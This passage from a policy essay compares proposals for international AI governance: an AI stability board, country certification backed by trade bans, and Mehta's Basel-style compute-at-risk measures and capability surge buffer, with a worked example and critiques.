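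An independent board would write the standard for AI developers' safety procedures, and outside auditors would check that developers followed it. This arrangement fits the case for process standards fairly well, and no president could dismiss the board. It might also suit other countries better than an American regulator would.

But the accounting standards spread because governments required them, and the SEC could demand reforms because foreign companies wanted to sell shares in New York. An AI board would need similar backing. Auditors can also fail when the company they check is paying them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors.

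### A stability board for AI

Unlike these designs, the FSB puts pressure on governments, which is why several people have proposed an equivalent for technology. Robert Fay of the Canadian think tank CIGI suggested a Digital Stability Board in 2019, mainly with online platforms in mind. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for a Geotechnology Stability Board in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It would bring national regulators together to prevent or contain crises caused by AI, and would work directly with the large companies. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division and has also endorsed Hassabis's plan.

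Pablo Hernández de Cos, who has run the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) since July 2025, made a related argument in an April 2024 speech as chair of the Basel Committee. He mostly discussed banks' own use of AI, but argued that AI's risks cross borders and that authorities should cooperate on them, as bank supervisors already do. His argument is strongest for banks, because the officials who would cooperate already have power over the banks using the AI.

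Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compares several models for governing AI, from civil aviation to nuclear power. The law professor Christina Parajon Skinner wrote its chapter on the BIS, the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF. Microsoft concluded that governments should ask which functions AI needs rather than which institution to copy. The book associates the FSB with managing new risks to global stability, and both the FSB and the FATF with setting standards and getting countries to apply them consistently. Microsoft also wants national rules to be compatible, which would save it a good deal of money because it sells in most countries, but would also help smaller developers.

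An AI body could borrow some functions of these financial institutions sooner than others. The institute network could already use a permanent home and staff like those at the BIS. Ratings and lists like the FATF's would first need a detailed standard. The FSB falls in between, because it could do little monitoring without the standards that the Basel Committee and others had already written. An AI stability board would currently have no common limits to monitor, and few of its members could give a developer binding orders.

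Such a board could still collect reports of serious incidents, look for weaknesses that several developers share, and present them to heads of government. The FSB operates with a small secretariat, so money would not be the main obstacle. It would be harder to get both the United States and China to join.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven colleagues, makes the toughest international proposal. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country regulates civilian AI properly. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, so a government could inspect its own developers without revealing their secrets to foreigners.

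Members would then ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI had gone into making them. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to apply both bans to be certified, which would give each new member's trading partners another reason to join. The proposal borrows from the FATF and the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. One co-author, Ranjit Lall, also wrote the study of how banks influenced Basel II.

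Of all the designs, this one gives market penalties the largest role. It would let a country without AI developers put pressure on one that has them. A government also could not escape the consequences by simply ignoring a bad report, as EU legislators largely ignored their poor grade from the Basel Committee.

The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023. More than a billion people now use AI, and a customs officer could not tell whether an engineer had used it to design a pump. A strict ban would cover nearly everything an uncertified country sells. A ban limited to AI services and the machines that run them would hurt the country much less. The chip ban is more practical because only a few countries can make the most advanced chips, but the United States controls much of that trade and already uses this control for its own purposes.

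Certification would also put little pressure on the United States and China, the countries where it matters most, because few governments would stop buying either country's goods if it failed. The FATF has been similarly cautious with the United States. The organisation would probably work best against smaller countries that tried to attract developers with lax rules. Such countries would be a real danger if the large powers ever agreed on strict rules, but they are not the main problem today.

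### Basel-style buffers for AI

Even a certifying body would need to know how much risk each developer was taking. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to measure it for the models that developers use inside their own companies, and for the industry as a whole. His first measure is the damage a model could do if it went wrong:

*compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

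Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, with 1 assigned to the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A second measure counts the hours experts spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access. A third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's example, a developer uses a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a research assistant. Mehta puts the model's autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, Mehta uses the top of his estimated ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, a rule that penalizes secrecy.

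| Measure | Result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3.2 × 10²⁵ as a central estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ as a cautious one | 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier |
| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The model falls into the strictest tier and fails both tests. The developer would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from changing software that other systems use, withhold it from additional users, and pay for an independent evaluation. The weighting counts the developer's 1,200 hours as only 360, which accounts for most of the hours lost. It counts the national AI institute's 80 hours as 32.

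Mehta also wants requirements to tighten when the whole industry speeds up, as they do under Basel III's countercyclical buffer. To set that buffer, bank regulators start from the gap between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the ratio's long-run trend. Under the Basel guide, the suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and rises in proportion to the full 2.5% at 10 points, so it is 1.25% at 6 points. Regulators can depart from the guide if they explain why.

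Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index in place of the credit gap. It would track how fast the leading developers' combined compute-at-risk had been growing, along with progress on standard agent benchmarks and any model that crossed a preset danger threshold. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly but could use its judgement. Mehta gives no value at which controls should tighten and leaves calibration to a pilot.

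Whether controls tighten would depend heavily on how he defines growth. If combined compute-at-risk went from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive half-years, the increase would double from 100 to 200, but the growth rate would stay at 100%. Controls based on the size of the increase would keep tightening for as long as exponential growth lasted, while controls based on the growth rate might not tighten at all.

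The relative scales create another problem. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, the leader would still score 1 and the other scores would not change, so this part of the index would miss the industry-wide change it is supposed to detect. If only the leader's model became twice as autonomous, the cautious estimate for the model in the example would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and that model would drop out of the strictest tier even though it had not changed. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage, but a fixed scale would be safer for the index. The benchmarks would detect some of the changes the scale misses.

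Most of the necessary data does not exist in a usable form. Developers do not report autonomy or reach under common rules, and the weights for testers' independence and access are placeholders. To spot shared risks, the coordinator would also need to know which developers rely on the same base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools. Mehta points out that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

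He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because an auditor cannot check a model's abilities against a balance sheet, AI changes much faster than lending, and no central bank could rescue the system after a failure. He expects developers to game the measures, as banks did with risk weights, so he wants standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with outside audits. He also admits that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance.

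The testing hours would be the easiest part to try first. Each AI institute already knows how long it spent testing a model and what access it had, so the network's members could publish this information before agreeing on how to measure autonomy.
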